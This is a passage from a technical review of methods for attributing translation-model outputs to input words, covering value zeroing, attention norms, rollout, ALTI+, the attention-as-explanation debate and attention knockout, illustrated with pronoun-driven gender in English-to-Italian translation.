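| Norms (2020) | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms with residual and normalisation (2021) | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

Value Zeroing scores highest in every column, but its lead over the 2020 norms in the classifier test is based on only twelve layers and could easily be due to chance. The correlations with blanking out are low for every method, and even Value Zeroing, at 0.31, ranks many words differently from their effect on the answer.

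The poor result for the 2021 norms is surprising, because they include more of the layer than the 2020 version. The test's scoring may be part of the reason. The scores in each sentence must sum to 1, and the 2021 norms assign the whole residual to the masked word itself, which leaves little for any other word. Value Zeroing leaves the residual out of the masked word's score, because it removes only value vectors.

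Scaling the scores to sum to 1 is common. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) does this when comparing several cue words for one target word, layer by layer. Scaling helps rank the words of a sentence, but a pronoun can then score 0.8 in a layer that hardly changes the noun. For the gender question, it would be safer to report the unscaled distances too.

### A large contribution can carry no gender

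Every measure so far gives the size of a contribution and leaves out what it contains. Take vectors with two coordinates, one for what a person knows about and one for gender, where positive means feminine. Suppose a head makes these additions to "librarian":

| | Addition | Length | Gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "knows" | (0.9, 0.0) | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| From "she" | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | +0.4 |
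| From "he", in the other sentence | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.4 |

"Knows" makes the largest addition, though it is unrelated to gender. The additions from "she" and "he" point in opposite directions on the one coordinate that should determine the Italian. But they have the same length, so a map of norms would be identical for the two sentences.

Value Zeroing has the same limitation. Zeroing the value vector of "she" removes its gender along with everything it shares with "he", such as being singular and being the subject of "knows". Losing those shared features alone could change the noun's vector a lot.

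To isolate gender, one can look for a direction in the model's vectors that separates the two kinds of sentence. For each minimal pair $s$, take the noun's vector after the attention step of a layer in the "she" sentence and subtract the one from the "he" sentence. Averaging the differences over $n$ pairs and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $u$:

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\tilde x^{\text{she}}_s-\tilde x^{\text{he}}_s\right),\qquad u=\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

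The gender contribution of token $j$ is then the dot product of $u$ with that token's piece of the noun's vector, using the exact split from the 2021 norms. In the table above, $u$ would be $(0, 1)$ and the dot products would be the numbers in the last column. They are signed and add up over tokens, so a feminine contribution from "she" and a masculine one from "analyst" partly cancel, as they do in the model.

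The direction should come from one set of professions and the scores from another, since almost any set of vectors contains some direction that separates the pairs used to find it. Each layer needs its own direction. The direction will also reflect anything else that regularly differs between "he" and "she" sentences, and the decoder may not use the direction. A useful check would compare pairs that the model translated correctly with pairs in which it wrote the masculine twice. If the noun's vector moves equally far along $u$ in both groups, the encoder is passing on the gender in the failed pairs too, and the error arises after the encoder.

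The closest published test is the classifier for grammatical number in the Value Zeroing study. In the fine-tuned BERT, the classifier improved most clearly at layers 4 and 9, where Value Zeroing also gave higher scores to the word that determines the number. The classifier shows that number is present in the vector, and Value Zeroing shows which word changed the vector, but neither directly links the number to that word, as a projection would.

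Minimal pairs also show how little a comparison of two attention maps can settle. If the pronoun gets weight $a_s$ and has transformed vector $f_s$ in the "she" sentence, and $a_h$ and $f_h$ in the "he" sentence, the difference between its two contributions is

$$a_sf_s-a_hf_h=\frac{a_s+a_h}{2}\,(f_s-f_h)+(a_s-a_h)\,\frac{f_s+f_h}{2}$$

Comparing the separate maps that Manna and colleagues drew for feminine and masculine pronouns shows only $a_s-a_h$, which is part of the last term. A head that gives both pronouns the same weight shows no difference in that comparison, but it could supply the entire gender difference if that weight is high and its transformed vectors for "she" and "he" differ.

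### Following the pronoun through several layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, is the simplest way to count the indirect paths from a pronoun to a noun. It averages the attention weights over the heads of a layer to get one matrix $A$ and mixes in the residual connection by assuming that it counts for half:

$$\hat A=0.5A+0.5I$$

The matrix $I$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so half of each token's vector carries over from the previous layer. Multiplying the matrices for all layers, from the last back to the first, gives each input token's share in each final vector.

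Take the tokens "librarian", "she" and "knows", in that order, and two layers. Each row belongs to the token that attends:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0&0.3\\0&0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{layer 2}}\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0&0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{layer 1}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.63&0.12&0.25\\0.09&0.76&0.15\\0.10&0.40&0.50\end{pmatrix}$$

The attention weight from "librarian" to "she" is zero in both layers, so an attention map would be blank there. But in layer 1, 0.4 of the vector for "knows" comes from "she", and in layer 2, 0.3 of the vector for "librarian" comes from "knows". The pronoun's share of the final vector for "librarian" is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

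Rollout uses raw weights, so a head's attention to the end marker counts in full, and the mixing ratios in BERT suggest that the assumed half is far too small for the residual. ALTI, a method published by Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà in 2022, keeps the matrix product but replaces the weights with better estimates of each token's share. It uses the exact split of the attention step into one piece per token. Call the output for token $i$ $\tilde x_i$ and the piece from token $j$ $T_i(x_j)$. The share of $j$ is

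$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\ \|\tilde x_i\|_1-\|\tilde x_i-T_i(x_j)\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \|\tilde x_i\|_1-\|\tilde x_i-T_i(x_k)\|_1\right)}$$

The subscript 1 means the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. A piece close to the output gets a large share, and a piece at least as far from the output as the zero vector gets none.

Under this rule, a pronoun can get a share of zero even when it changes how gender is represented. Suppose the noun's own piece is (1.7, 0.9), with a feminine lean in the second coordinate, and "he" adds (0, −0.4). The output is (1.7, 0.5), whose coordinates sum to 2.2. The distance from the output to the piece from "he" is 1.7 + 0.9 = 2.6. Because this is more than 2.2, "he" gets a share of zero, even though it reduced the feminine lean by almost half. ALTI could therefore miss the pronoun's contribution in the anti-stereotypical sentences that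 make minimal pairs difficult, where the pronoun has to offset the noun's lean.

ALTI covers encoders only. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* extends it to the decoder under the name ALTI+. Let $C^{\text{enc}}$ be the product of the encoder's matrices. In each decoder layer $l$, the method multiplies the shares that cross-attention takes from the encoder's output by $C^{\text{enc}}$, which traces them back to the English words. It then adds what reaches the layer through the tokens of the translation so far:

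$$R^{\,l}=C^{\,l}_{\text{dec}}\,R^{\,l-1}+C^{\,l}_{\text{cross}}\,C^{\text{enc}}$$

$R^{\,l}$ holds each source token's share after layer $l$, starting from $R^{\,0}=0$, and $C^{\,l}_{\text{dec}}$ holds the shares from the translation so far. The final result divides each prediction between the source words and the words already written.

The study applied the encoder part to 1,000 German sentences. On average, 41% of each final encoder vector came from the input token at the same position in a six-layer German-English model, and 47% in a twelve-layer model for 100 languages. More than half came from other positions, so a pronoun could substantially affect a noun, though the study did not measure pronouns separately. If none of a token's contribution returned to its original position after leaving it, these averages would correspond to each position keeping about 86% per layer in the six-layer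 model and 94% in the twelve-layer model.

A reader could overestimate or underestimate the pronoun's influence from a share this size. The study cites Brunner and colleagues, who found that an input token accounted for only about 10% of its own final vector in another encoder, but they could still identify the token from that vector 93% of the time. Gender in these sentences has two possible values, so a pronoun could determine it with a very small share.

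On the word alignment test, ALTI's shares from cross-attention had an error rate of 38.8%, against 41.4% for the 2020 norms and 42.5% for the norms with residual and normalisation. The rate for plain weights with the end tokens removed was only slightly higher than ALTI's, at 39.3%. ALTI+ gave more distinctive results for whole sentences. The source's share fell when the researchers made the model produce fluent translations unrelated to the German. It was also lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa than into French and Spanish.

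### What the matrix product assumes

The methods differ in how much of the model they include.

| | Value vectors | Residual connection | Feed-forward network | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | No | No | No | No |
| Rollout | No | Assumed to be half | No | Yes |
| Norms (2020) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Norms (2021) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ALTI and ALTI+ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
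| Value Zeroing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when combined with rollout |

ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network, which brings in nothing from other words but can amplify one part of a vector and suppress another. If "she" makes up 10% of the noun's vector before the network and the network amplifies the gender information, the pronoun may account for far more than 10% of the output, but ALTI still assigns it 10%.

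Multiplying the matrices also assumes that each layer preserves the proportions of the contributions mixed into a vector. In the example, "knows" was 40% "she", so rollout treats 40% of anything taken from "knows" as coming from "she". But the next layer's value matrix might keep only the gender information in "knows" and discard the rest, or do the opposite. The pronoun's true share along that path could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, but the product is 0.12 in every case. Using Value Zeroing scores in the matrices takes the feed-forward networks into account but still assumes that the proportions are preserved.

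The shares are also never negative. If one path carries a feminine signal to the noun and another carries an equally strong masculine one, the signals would cancel in the model, but rollout and ALTI add their sizes. Even the exact split holds only for the given sentence, because it treats the standard deviation $s(y)$ as fixed. A different pronoun would change both $s(y)$ and the attention weights.

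Finally, ALTI+ leaves out the last step, in which the decoder turns its vector into a probability for every word. It can therefore estimate how much "she" contributed to the vector from which the model produced "la", but not whether "she" made "la" more likely than "il".

### Four routes from the pronoun to the Italian noun

The most direct route, which Manna and colleagues looked for, runs through the encoder's vector for "librarian". Only this route appears as attention from the noun to the pronoun. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) gives some evidence that gender in the encoder matters. In that study, the systems whose encoder vectors let a classifier recover gender better also translated gender more accurately. But the result compares whole systems that differ in other ways, and the classifier can't show how the gender entered a vector.

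Gender can also travel through other source words, as it did through "knows" in the rollout example. Such a word might pass gender on to "librarian" in a later layer, or the decoder might read it directly from that word. Many tokens could play this role, since Wisniewski and colleagues found gender in every token representation of their French-English model. The end marker is one of them, although a decoder that gives it a value vector close to zero would get little from it.

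Alternatively, the decoder can read the pronoun's own position through cross-attention when it chooses the article. It then needs information that "she" refers to the librarian and not the analyst. The encoder could supply this by having "she" attend to "librarian", so that the pronoun's vector encodes its referent. In that case the important encoder weight would run from the pronoun to the noun, the opposite direction to the one in the maps.

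In the fourth route, the decoder can make the noun agree with the Italian article it has already written. This explains the noun's ending but not the article's gender, which must have come from the English sentence by one of the other routes.

*Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* reports cross-attention in a German-English model that fits this division of labour. When the decoder relies on the translation so far, it tends to place more than half of its attention on the end marker or final punctuation. It did this for 24% of English nouns but only 9.4% of determiners, a class that includes articles. English articles have no gender, though, so these figures can't be used to assess agreement.

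ALTI+ could put rough numbers on the routes that lead to the article. Suppose that when a decoder with a single layer chooses "la", it takes shares of 0.40 from the encoder's vector at "librarian", 0.10 from the one at "she" and 0.20 from the one at "knows". The other 0.30 comes from the Italian so far. Using the encoder shares from the rollout example, the pronoun reaches the article as follows:

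| Position the decoder reads | Share taken from it | Share of "she" in its vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| librarian | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| she | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| knows | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |

The decoder takes more from "librarian" than from the other two positions together, but less than a quarter of the pronoun's total share of 0.204 passes through the vector for "librarian". In this example, that part reached "librarian" through "knows".

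### How much the encoder leaves to the decoder

The architecture may determine whether the encoder needs to put gender into the noun. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem in French speech recognition. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same, so a system that transcribes "les livres" has to infer the plural "s" from the article "les", which sounds different from the singular "le".

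They compared two families of models on 1,000 recordings in which every model had transcribed the relevant words correctly. The wav2vec2 models have only an encoder, and the spoken article clearly contributed to the noun's vectors. In one of these models, the contribution was strongest in the middle layers according to Value Zeroing and the other measures, while the same network with random weights had low, even scores. Whisper also has a decoder. Its encoder moved little information from the spoken article to the noun, and the decisive contribution came from the article that the decoder had already written.

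This is the clearest evidence that a model can get agreement right even when its encoder contributes little to it. If OPUS-MT behaved like Whisper, the encoder's vector for "librarian" might contain little information about the pronoun's gender, even in accurate pairs.

But in French, the word that settles the number comes first, so Whisper has already written "les" when it reaches the noun. A translation model has no such earlier word when it chooses between "la" and "il". The Whisper result is therefore much more relevant to the ending of "bibliotecaria" than to the article before it. Text encoders may also mix information across positions more than Whisper's does, as ALTI's figures for the two translation models suggest. Repeating Mohebbi and colleagues' experiment on English and Italian would require scoring the article and the noun separately.

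## The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output

An attention map that links "librarian" to "she" is convincing partly because a human reader makes the same link. The map is a plausible explanation of the translation because it looks right to people. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to produce its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can have either property without the other.

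Suppose a model writes "la bibliotecaria" because most librarians in its training text were women, and the pronoun has no effect. A high weight from "librarian" to "she" would still look like a sensible explanation, but it would be unfaithful. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) warns that attention maps can look linguistically sensible even when the computation behind them doesn't relate the words to each other. The dispute that began in 2019 is mostly about faithfulness, though some of the disagreement comes from people using "explanation" for both sensible-looking accounts and faithful ones.

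### Different weights, same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier uses the average to decide, for example, whether a film review is positive. Their experiments covered seven two-class text datasets, as well as question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

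Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights are faithful, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. One such measure is the gradient, which shows how quickly the output changes as a word's input changes, and another is the change in output when the word is left out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across all the tasks. For leaving words out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Agreement was much better in simple models whose encoder processes each word separately, with τ between 0.48 and 0.84 for gradients.

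Their better-known argument concerns alternative weights. It has four steps:

1. If attention weights explain an output, they identify the words responsible for it.
2. If very different weights give the same output, they are an equally good explanation of it.
3. Explanations that identify different words can't both be right.
4. Such alternative weights exist for many texts, so the original weights don't show why the model gave its output.

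Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gives "waste" a high weight, and a reader would conclude that this word led the model to rate the review as negative. But they found other weights that highlight "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative.

To find such weights, they kept the trained model's word vectors fixed and searched separately for each text. For a single alternative $\tilde\alpha$ to the original weights $\hat\alpha$, the search is

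$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of attention weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they put weight on no words in common. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the model's output probabilities, which had to stay within 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals by close to the maximum JSD. Shuffling the weights at random also had little effect on the output in many cases, even when one word had started with a large share. The main exception was the diabetes task, where a few words in a hospital record indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

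Mixing in the encoder could explain why the weights matter so little. Suppose the vector for "waste" carries a sentiment of −3, the vector for "was" carries 0, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The average is −2.7, and swapping the weights changes it to −0.3. But a BiLSTM can copy the signal from "waste" into the vectors of neighbouring words. If both vectors carry −3, the average is −3 whatever the weights. "Waste" is still the reason for the negative output, but the weights no longer show this. Jain and Wallace suspected the same cause, which would also explain why attention agreed better with gradients in the simple models.

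A translation encoder also mixes information between words, so moving a head's attention from "she" to "knows" in layer 2 might not change the translated noun's gender, even though that gender comes from "she".

### What Wiegreffe and Pinter accept and reject

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the comparison of attention weights with gradients and with the effects of leaving out words, but they objected to the argument from alternative weights.

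Wiegreffe and Pinter reject step 2, because a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject step 3. They argue that attention provides an explanation, and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make it false. A classifier that reduces 179 words to a single number can reach the same number in many ways.

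Jain and Wallace had anticipated both objections. They acknowledged that a model's attention layer might be unlikely to produce their weights, and that an output might have several plausible explanations. They answered the second objection by saying that a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

To replace hand-made weights with learned ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the original's outputs while keeping its attention weights as different as possible:

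$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the new model, which they call the adversary, $b$ is the original, KL is another measure of difference between weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. They also used each model's weights in a simple classifier that sees one word at a time. Weights that favour informative words should help this classifier too. The results below are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and are 1 for a perfect classifier. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains whole reviews.

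| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Model with equal weights on all words | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary ($\lambda=0.001$) | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Difference between the adversary's weights and the original's (JSD) | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simple classifier with the original's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
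| Simple classifier with the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversarial results support Jain and Wallace on step 4. On IMDb, an adversarial model learned very different attention weights and classified just as well. On diabetes, it lost accuracy, but a milder adversary ($\lambda=0.0002$) matched the original model's accuracy with weights that differed from the original's by a JSD of 0.409. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such weights exist for some tasks, but they found that searching for them separately for each text greatly exaggerates how easily the weights can change.

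The equal-weights model shows that some tasks are poor tests of attention. On two sets of news articles, it scored within 0.01 of the original model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both sets. Changing the attention weights should have little effect on a model that hardly depends on them.

The simple classifier did much worse with the adversary's weights than with the original weights on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the original weights capture something real about the words. They are probably right, but the result doesn't test whether the weights are faithful to the model's computation. The adversary may have moved the signal from "waste" into the vector for "was" and then attended to "was". Its weights would then be faithful to its own computation but useless to a classifier that receives only the word "was".

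*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) raises a related problem. The adversary is a newly trained model, so even if its weights are very different from the original's, both sets could be valid explanations, each faithful to its own model. In that case, the difference wouldn't show that the original's weights are unfaithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a model's output depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful. For faithful explanations, they agree that Jain and Wallace's exclusivity requirement is well defined, and they warn researchers against treating attention as the only true account of a model's decision. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

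The task also matters. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and natural language inference, but the method failed to produce different weights. The survey *Attention, please!* (2021) describes a study in which attention weights were essential to explaining models that process pairs of texts. Translation also relates two texts, so the results for film reviews may make cross-attention look less informative than it is. This argument applies less to the encoder, which processes only the English sentence.

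### Removing the highest weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an attention weight to zero in a trained classifier, instead of searching for alternative weights. They then rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. Most used a recurrent encoder or one that mixes only neighbouring words, and some had neither.

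Serrano and Smith found that removing the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in more than 80% of the texts in each dataset, removing it didn't change the model's decision. As a possible explanation, they suggest that several sentences in a document may each be enough to identify its topic.

They then removed weights from highest to lowest until the decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after a few removals. They compared this order with one based on gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision in fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing causes the difference.

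This test doesn't depend on step 3, so the reply that several explanations can be true at once doesn't affect it. Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection partly applies, because Serrano and Smith also changed weights that the model had computed. However, they asked only how much the output depends on a given weight, which doesn't require that the model could have produced the new weights itself. Unfamiliar weights could still affect the model in ways unrelated to the removed word, and Serrano and Smith rescaled the weights partly to limit this.

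They doubted that their test would suit translation, where the model chooses among thousands of words and almost any change might alter the output. Gender is an easier case because the choice is mostly between two forms, such as "la" and "il". They also warned that self-attention and models with several attention heads could behave differently.

Their classifiers also differ from a translation encoder in that all information about the text passes through the final attention layer, so it is striking when a large change there has no effect. OPUS-MT's encoder has 48 heads, and residual connections bypass all of them. Changing one head's weight could therefore easily have no effect, even if the model depends on attention as a whole to carry the pronoun's gender.

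### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the original studies used encoder models for classification. Newer work on language models has mostly tested the assumption that the output depends on whatever receives a high attention weight.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models instructed not to use a particular word. In the cases where the forbidden word was most likely, the average attention weight on "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed. The average weight on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. These weights do not explain why the outcomes differed, but they are averaged over all heads and layers, so a single head could have behaved differently.

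*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) compared weights with the effects of removal. Its weights determine how much a layer takes from earlier parts of the network and don't measure attention between words. In the feed-forward layers, removing the source with the largest average weight, 0.603, reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25. Removing the original word vectors, which had less than half that weight, reduced it by 6.38. The average weights therefore gave the wrong order of importance for these two sources.

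Researchers still use Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that attention is one explanation among others, but some now also test whether the attended text affects the output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the reply and checks whether predictions change when the most-attended sentences are removed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, considers the dispute largely settled. It treats attention weights as a partial signal, useful for suggesting hypotheses that need a causal test. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), even removing a head supports a causal claim only if the code is correct and the controls are suitable.

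### Changing cross-attention in a translation model

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) asked Jain and Wallace's question about translation. They trained a German-English model with a recurrent encoder and decoder and one cross-attention mechanism. As the model produced each English token, they changed the weights so that a different German word had the highest weight, or all the German words had equal weights. They checked whether the model still chose the same token. Each change applied to only one token, so it couldn't affect later ones.

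In translating one German sentence, the model put most of its attention weight on "verfügbar" when it produced "accessible". When Moradi and colleagues moved that weight to "alle" (all), the model still produced "accessible".

Over the whole test set, they counted how often function words such as "the" and "of" survived a change, and made a separate count for content words such as "world".

| Change to the weights | Function words that survived | Content words that survived |
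|---|---|---|
| Shuffle them | 33% | 6% |
| Make them all equal | 53% | 11% |
| Remove the highest | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of these three | 68% | 21% |
| Keep only the highest | 71% | 83% |
| Keep the highest, spread the rest evenly | 86% | 86% |

About two thirds of the output tokens were function words, so roughly half of all tokens (0.68 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.21 ≈ 0.53) stayed the same under at least one of the first three changes to the attention weights. Moradi and colleagues note that the true share may be higher, since other weights might also preserve a token. They conclude that attention can't reliably explain the model's choices.

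For content words, their results give more support to attention as an explanation. Nearly four fifths of these words changed under all three interventions, and 83% stayed the same when only the highest weight was kept. In this model, the German word with the highest weight usually supplied what the decoder needed to produce a content word.

Function words depend more on the translation so far. The end marker survived in 94% of cases and "the" in 82%. These rates are a poor guide to Italian articles. English has one form of "the" for every noun, so the decoder only has to predict that an article comes next. To choose between "la" and "il" for the librarian, it needs information from the English sentence. Even if "la" survived equal weights, that information could still have come from "she", because equal weights leave some attention on every source word.

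More importantly, these experiments changed cross-attention but not the encoder. If encoder self-attention had already mixed the gender of "she" into "librarian" and its neighbours, the model could still produce "la" after many changes to cross-attention.

### When a wrong alignment is faithful

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) defend attention as an explanation of translation models' output in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences but Largely Explain Model Predictions*. They argue that in many cases where attention weights misalign words, the weights still correctly show where the model got its information.

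To test this, they measured how much each output token depends on the German sentence. They added a little random noise to the German input vectors, repeated this $N$ times, and recorded how much the token's probability varied:

$$C_S(y_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(P_n(y_t)-\bar P(y_t)\right)^2$$

Here $P_n(y_t)$ is the probability of token $y_t$ in repetition $n$, and $\bar P(y_t)$ is its average over the repetitions. They then did the same with noise in the English translation so far.

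In the main example, "gentlemen" follows "ladies and". The noise test showed that the model depended heavily on the English words already written, and gradients pointed to "ladies" in particular. At this step, cross-attention was mostly on the end marker and the final full stop. An alignment test counts this as an error, because a person would link "gentlemen" to a German word. But the weights still reflect what the model did, because the end marker's value vector is almost zero and the decoder therefore takes little from the German.

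In the best layer, three kinds of error involving the end marker or final punctuation made up 60.6% of all alignment errors on the test set. The decoder placed more than half of its attention on these tokens for 49.1% of prepositions and similar words, but for only 6.8% of numerals. This fits the account, since a preposition can often be predicted from the words before it and a numeral rarely can.

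"Largely explain" is still a strong claim for this evidence. The weights show how much the decoder takes from the source as a whole, and even that requires knowing the value vectors. (ALTI+ later estimated the same split between source and translation with a method that includes these vectors.) The result doesn't establish that a high weight on an ordinary word, such as "she", means the output depended on that word.

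This explanation of the end marker doesn't apply to the weight from "librarian" to "she", because the encoder has no partial translation to rely on.

### Translating with fixed attention in the encoder

Raganato and colleagues trained some models with seven fixed heads in each encoder layer, which translated almost as well as ordinary models, and others with all eight heads fixed. Comparing these models shows the difference between attention that a model can do without and attention that has no effect. The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers.

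| | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned heads | 25.02 | 30.99 |
| Seven fixed heads and one learned head | 24.63 | 30.61 |
| The same model with the learned head switched off after training | 24.05 | 29.83 |
| Eight fixed heads from the start | 24.64 | 30.56 |

Fixing the last head from the start of training barely lowered the score. Switching off the learned head in a trained model lowered it by 0.58 and 0.78 points, because the rest of that model had adapted to the head during training. OPUS-MT is also already trained, so it may depend on a learned head in layer 2 even if another model could learn to translate equally well without one.

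Fixed heads can also matter a great deal. Switching off the head that always attends to the previous token lowered translation scores by more than 3 points in both directions. Its weights are the same for every sentence of a given length, so we can't learn from them how the model handled a particular sentence, even though the translations depend on them.

A fixed pattern can even carry gender from a pronoun to a noun. One head skips the next token and spreads its attention over the rest of the sentence, with less for tokens further away. If $m$ tokens remain, their weights are proportional to $m^3$, $(m-1)^3$ and so on down to 1. In the librarian sentence, "she" comes two places after "librarian" and is the first of seven remaining tokens, counting the full stop. The weight from "librarian" to "she" is therefore

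$$\frac{7^3}{7^3+6^3+5^3+4^3+3^3+2^3+1^3}=\frac{343}{784}\approx 0.44$$

This head would give any word in that position the same weight, but it would still add the value vector of "she", including any gender information it carries, to the noun's representation.

A wrong gender barely changes a BLEU score, but Raganato and colleagues also ran two more specific tests, on models with six decoder layers. Switching off the learned head did not affect whether German verbs agreed with their subjects. But it lowered accuracy in choosing between meanings of ambiguous German words from 83.4% to 81.6% on one test set and from 77.2% to 75.7% on another.

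Choosing the librarian's gender resembles both tasks. It is a matter of agreement, but the word that indicates the gender may be far from the noun, as the clues to an ambiguous word's meaning often are. Raganato and colleagues didn't test gender, so their results don't show whether a model with fixed encoder attention would translate "librarian ... she" less accurately.

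## What each kind of intervention estimates

A researcher who wants to know how "she" leads to "la bibliotecaria" can change the sentence, an attention weight or a vector. These changes measure different effects, and none of them alters the model's learned parameters. The researcher can also hold the Italian so far constant, for example "L'analista ha consultato", and measure the probability that the next word is "la".

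| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What the change in the probability of "la" shows |
|---|---|---|
| The pronoun in the English sentence | All the other words | How much the pronoun matters, over all routes together |
| The noun's attention weight on the pronoun, set to 0 | The sentence, and everything the model computes before that head | Whether the model needs that link |
| The same weight, set to a value C | As above | Whether the model needs the link (low C) or would benefit from a stronger one (high C) |
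| One vector, replaced with its counterpart from the other sentence | The sentence, and every other vector up to that layer | Whether the gender in that vector is enough to change the article, or necessary to keep it |

Everything the model computes after the change is free to respond.

### Swapping the pronoun

Suppose the probability of "la" is 0.80 with "she" and 0.20 with "he". The difference, 0.60, is the total effect of the pronoun on the article in this sentence.

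In a drug trial, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that neural models don't have this problem, because a researcher can run the same sentence under both conditions. An accurate minimal pair is this kind of test, so it is causal evidence by itself, provided that the decoder doesn't pick words at random.

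A failed pair is weaker evidence because Minimal Pair Accuracy doesn't count effects that leave the model's word choice unchanged. For example, swapping "he" for "she" might raise the probability of "la" from 0.10 to 0.45, an effect of 0.35, but the model would still write "il" both times.

The total effect also depends on the comparison. If the probability of "la" were 0.35 with "they", then "she" would raise it by 0.45 and "he" would lower it by only 0.15, as one would expect from a model that treats the masculine as its default. (The comparison isn't perfect, because "they" also changes "knows" to "know".)

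The swap leaves the route open, which is why researchers also intervene inside the model.

### Blocking a link

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. To stop one token from attending to another, they set the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. They tested the decoder-only models GPT-2 and GPT-J on sentences that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in every head over several middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. They note that knockout tests where information moves, whereas restoring saved vectors tests where it is located.

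Blocking also changes the other weights. In the invented row for "librarian", the exponentials of the scores were 1, 4, 1, 10, 2 and 2, and the 10 was for "she". Blocking "she" removes the 10, so the total falls from 20 to 10 and every other weight doubles. The weight of "librarian" on itself, for example, rises from 0.20 to 0.40. In the coordinate that carries gender, the head's output falls from 1.2 to 0.4. Value Zeroing would give 0.2, because it does not change the weights.

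One way to cancel this side effect is to measure the pronoun swap with and without the block. Before blocking, the head's output is 1.2 with "she" and −0.8 with "he", a difference of 2.0. After blocking, it is 0.4 in both sentences. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) combines the two methods in a similar way for models that choose among options with names and descriptions. It repeats the measurement of the decision with swapped names under each block.

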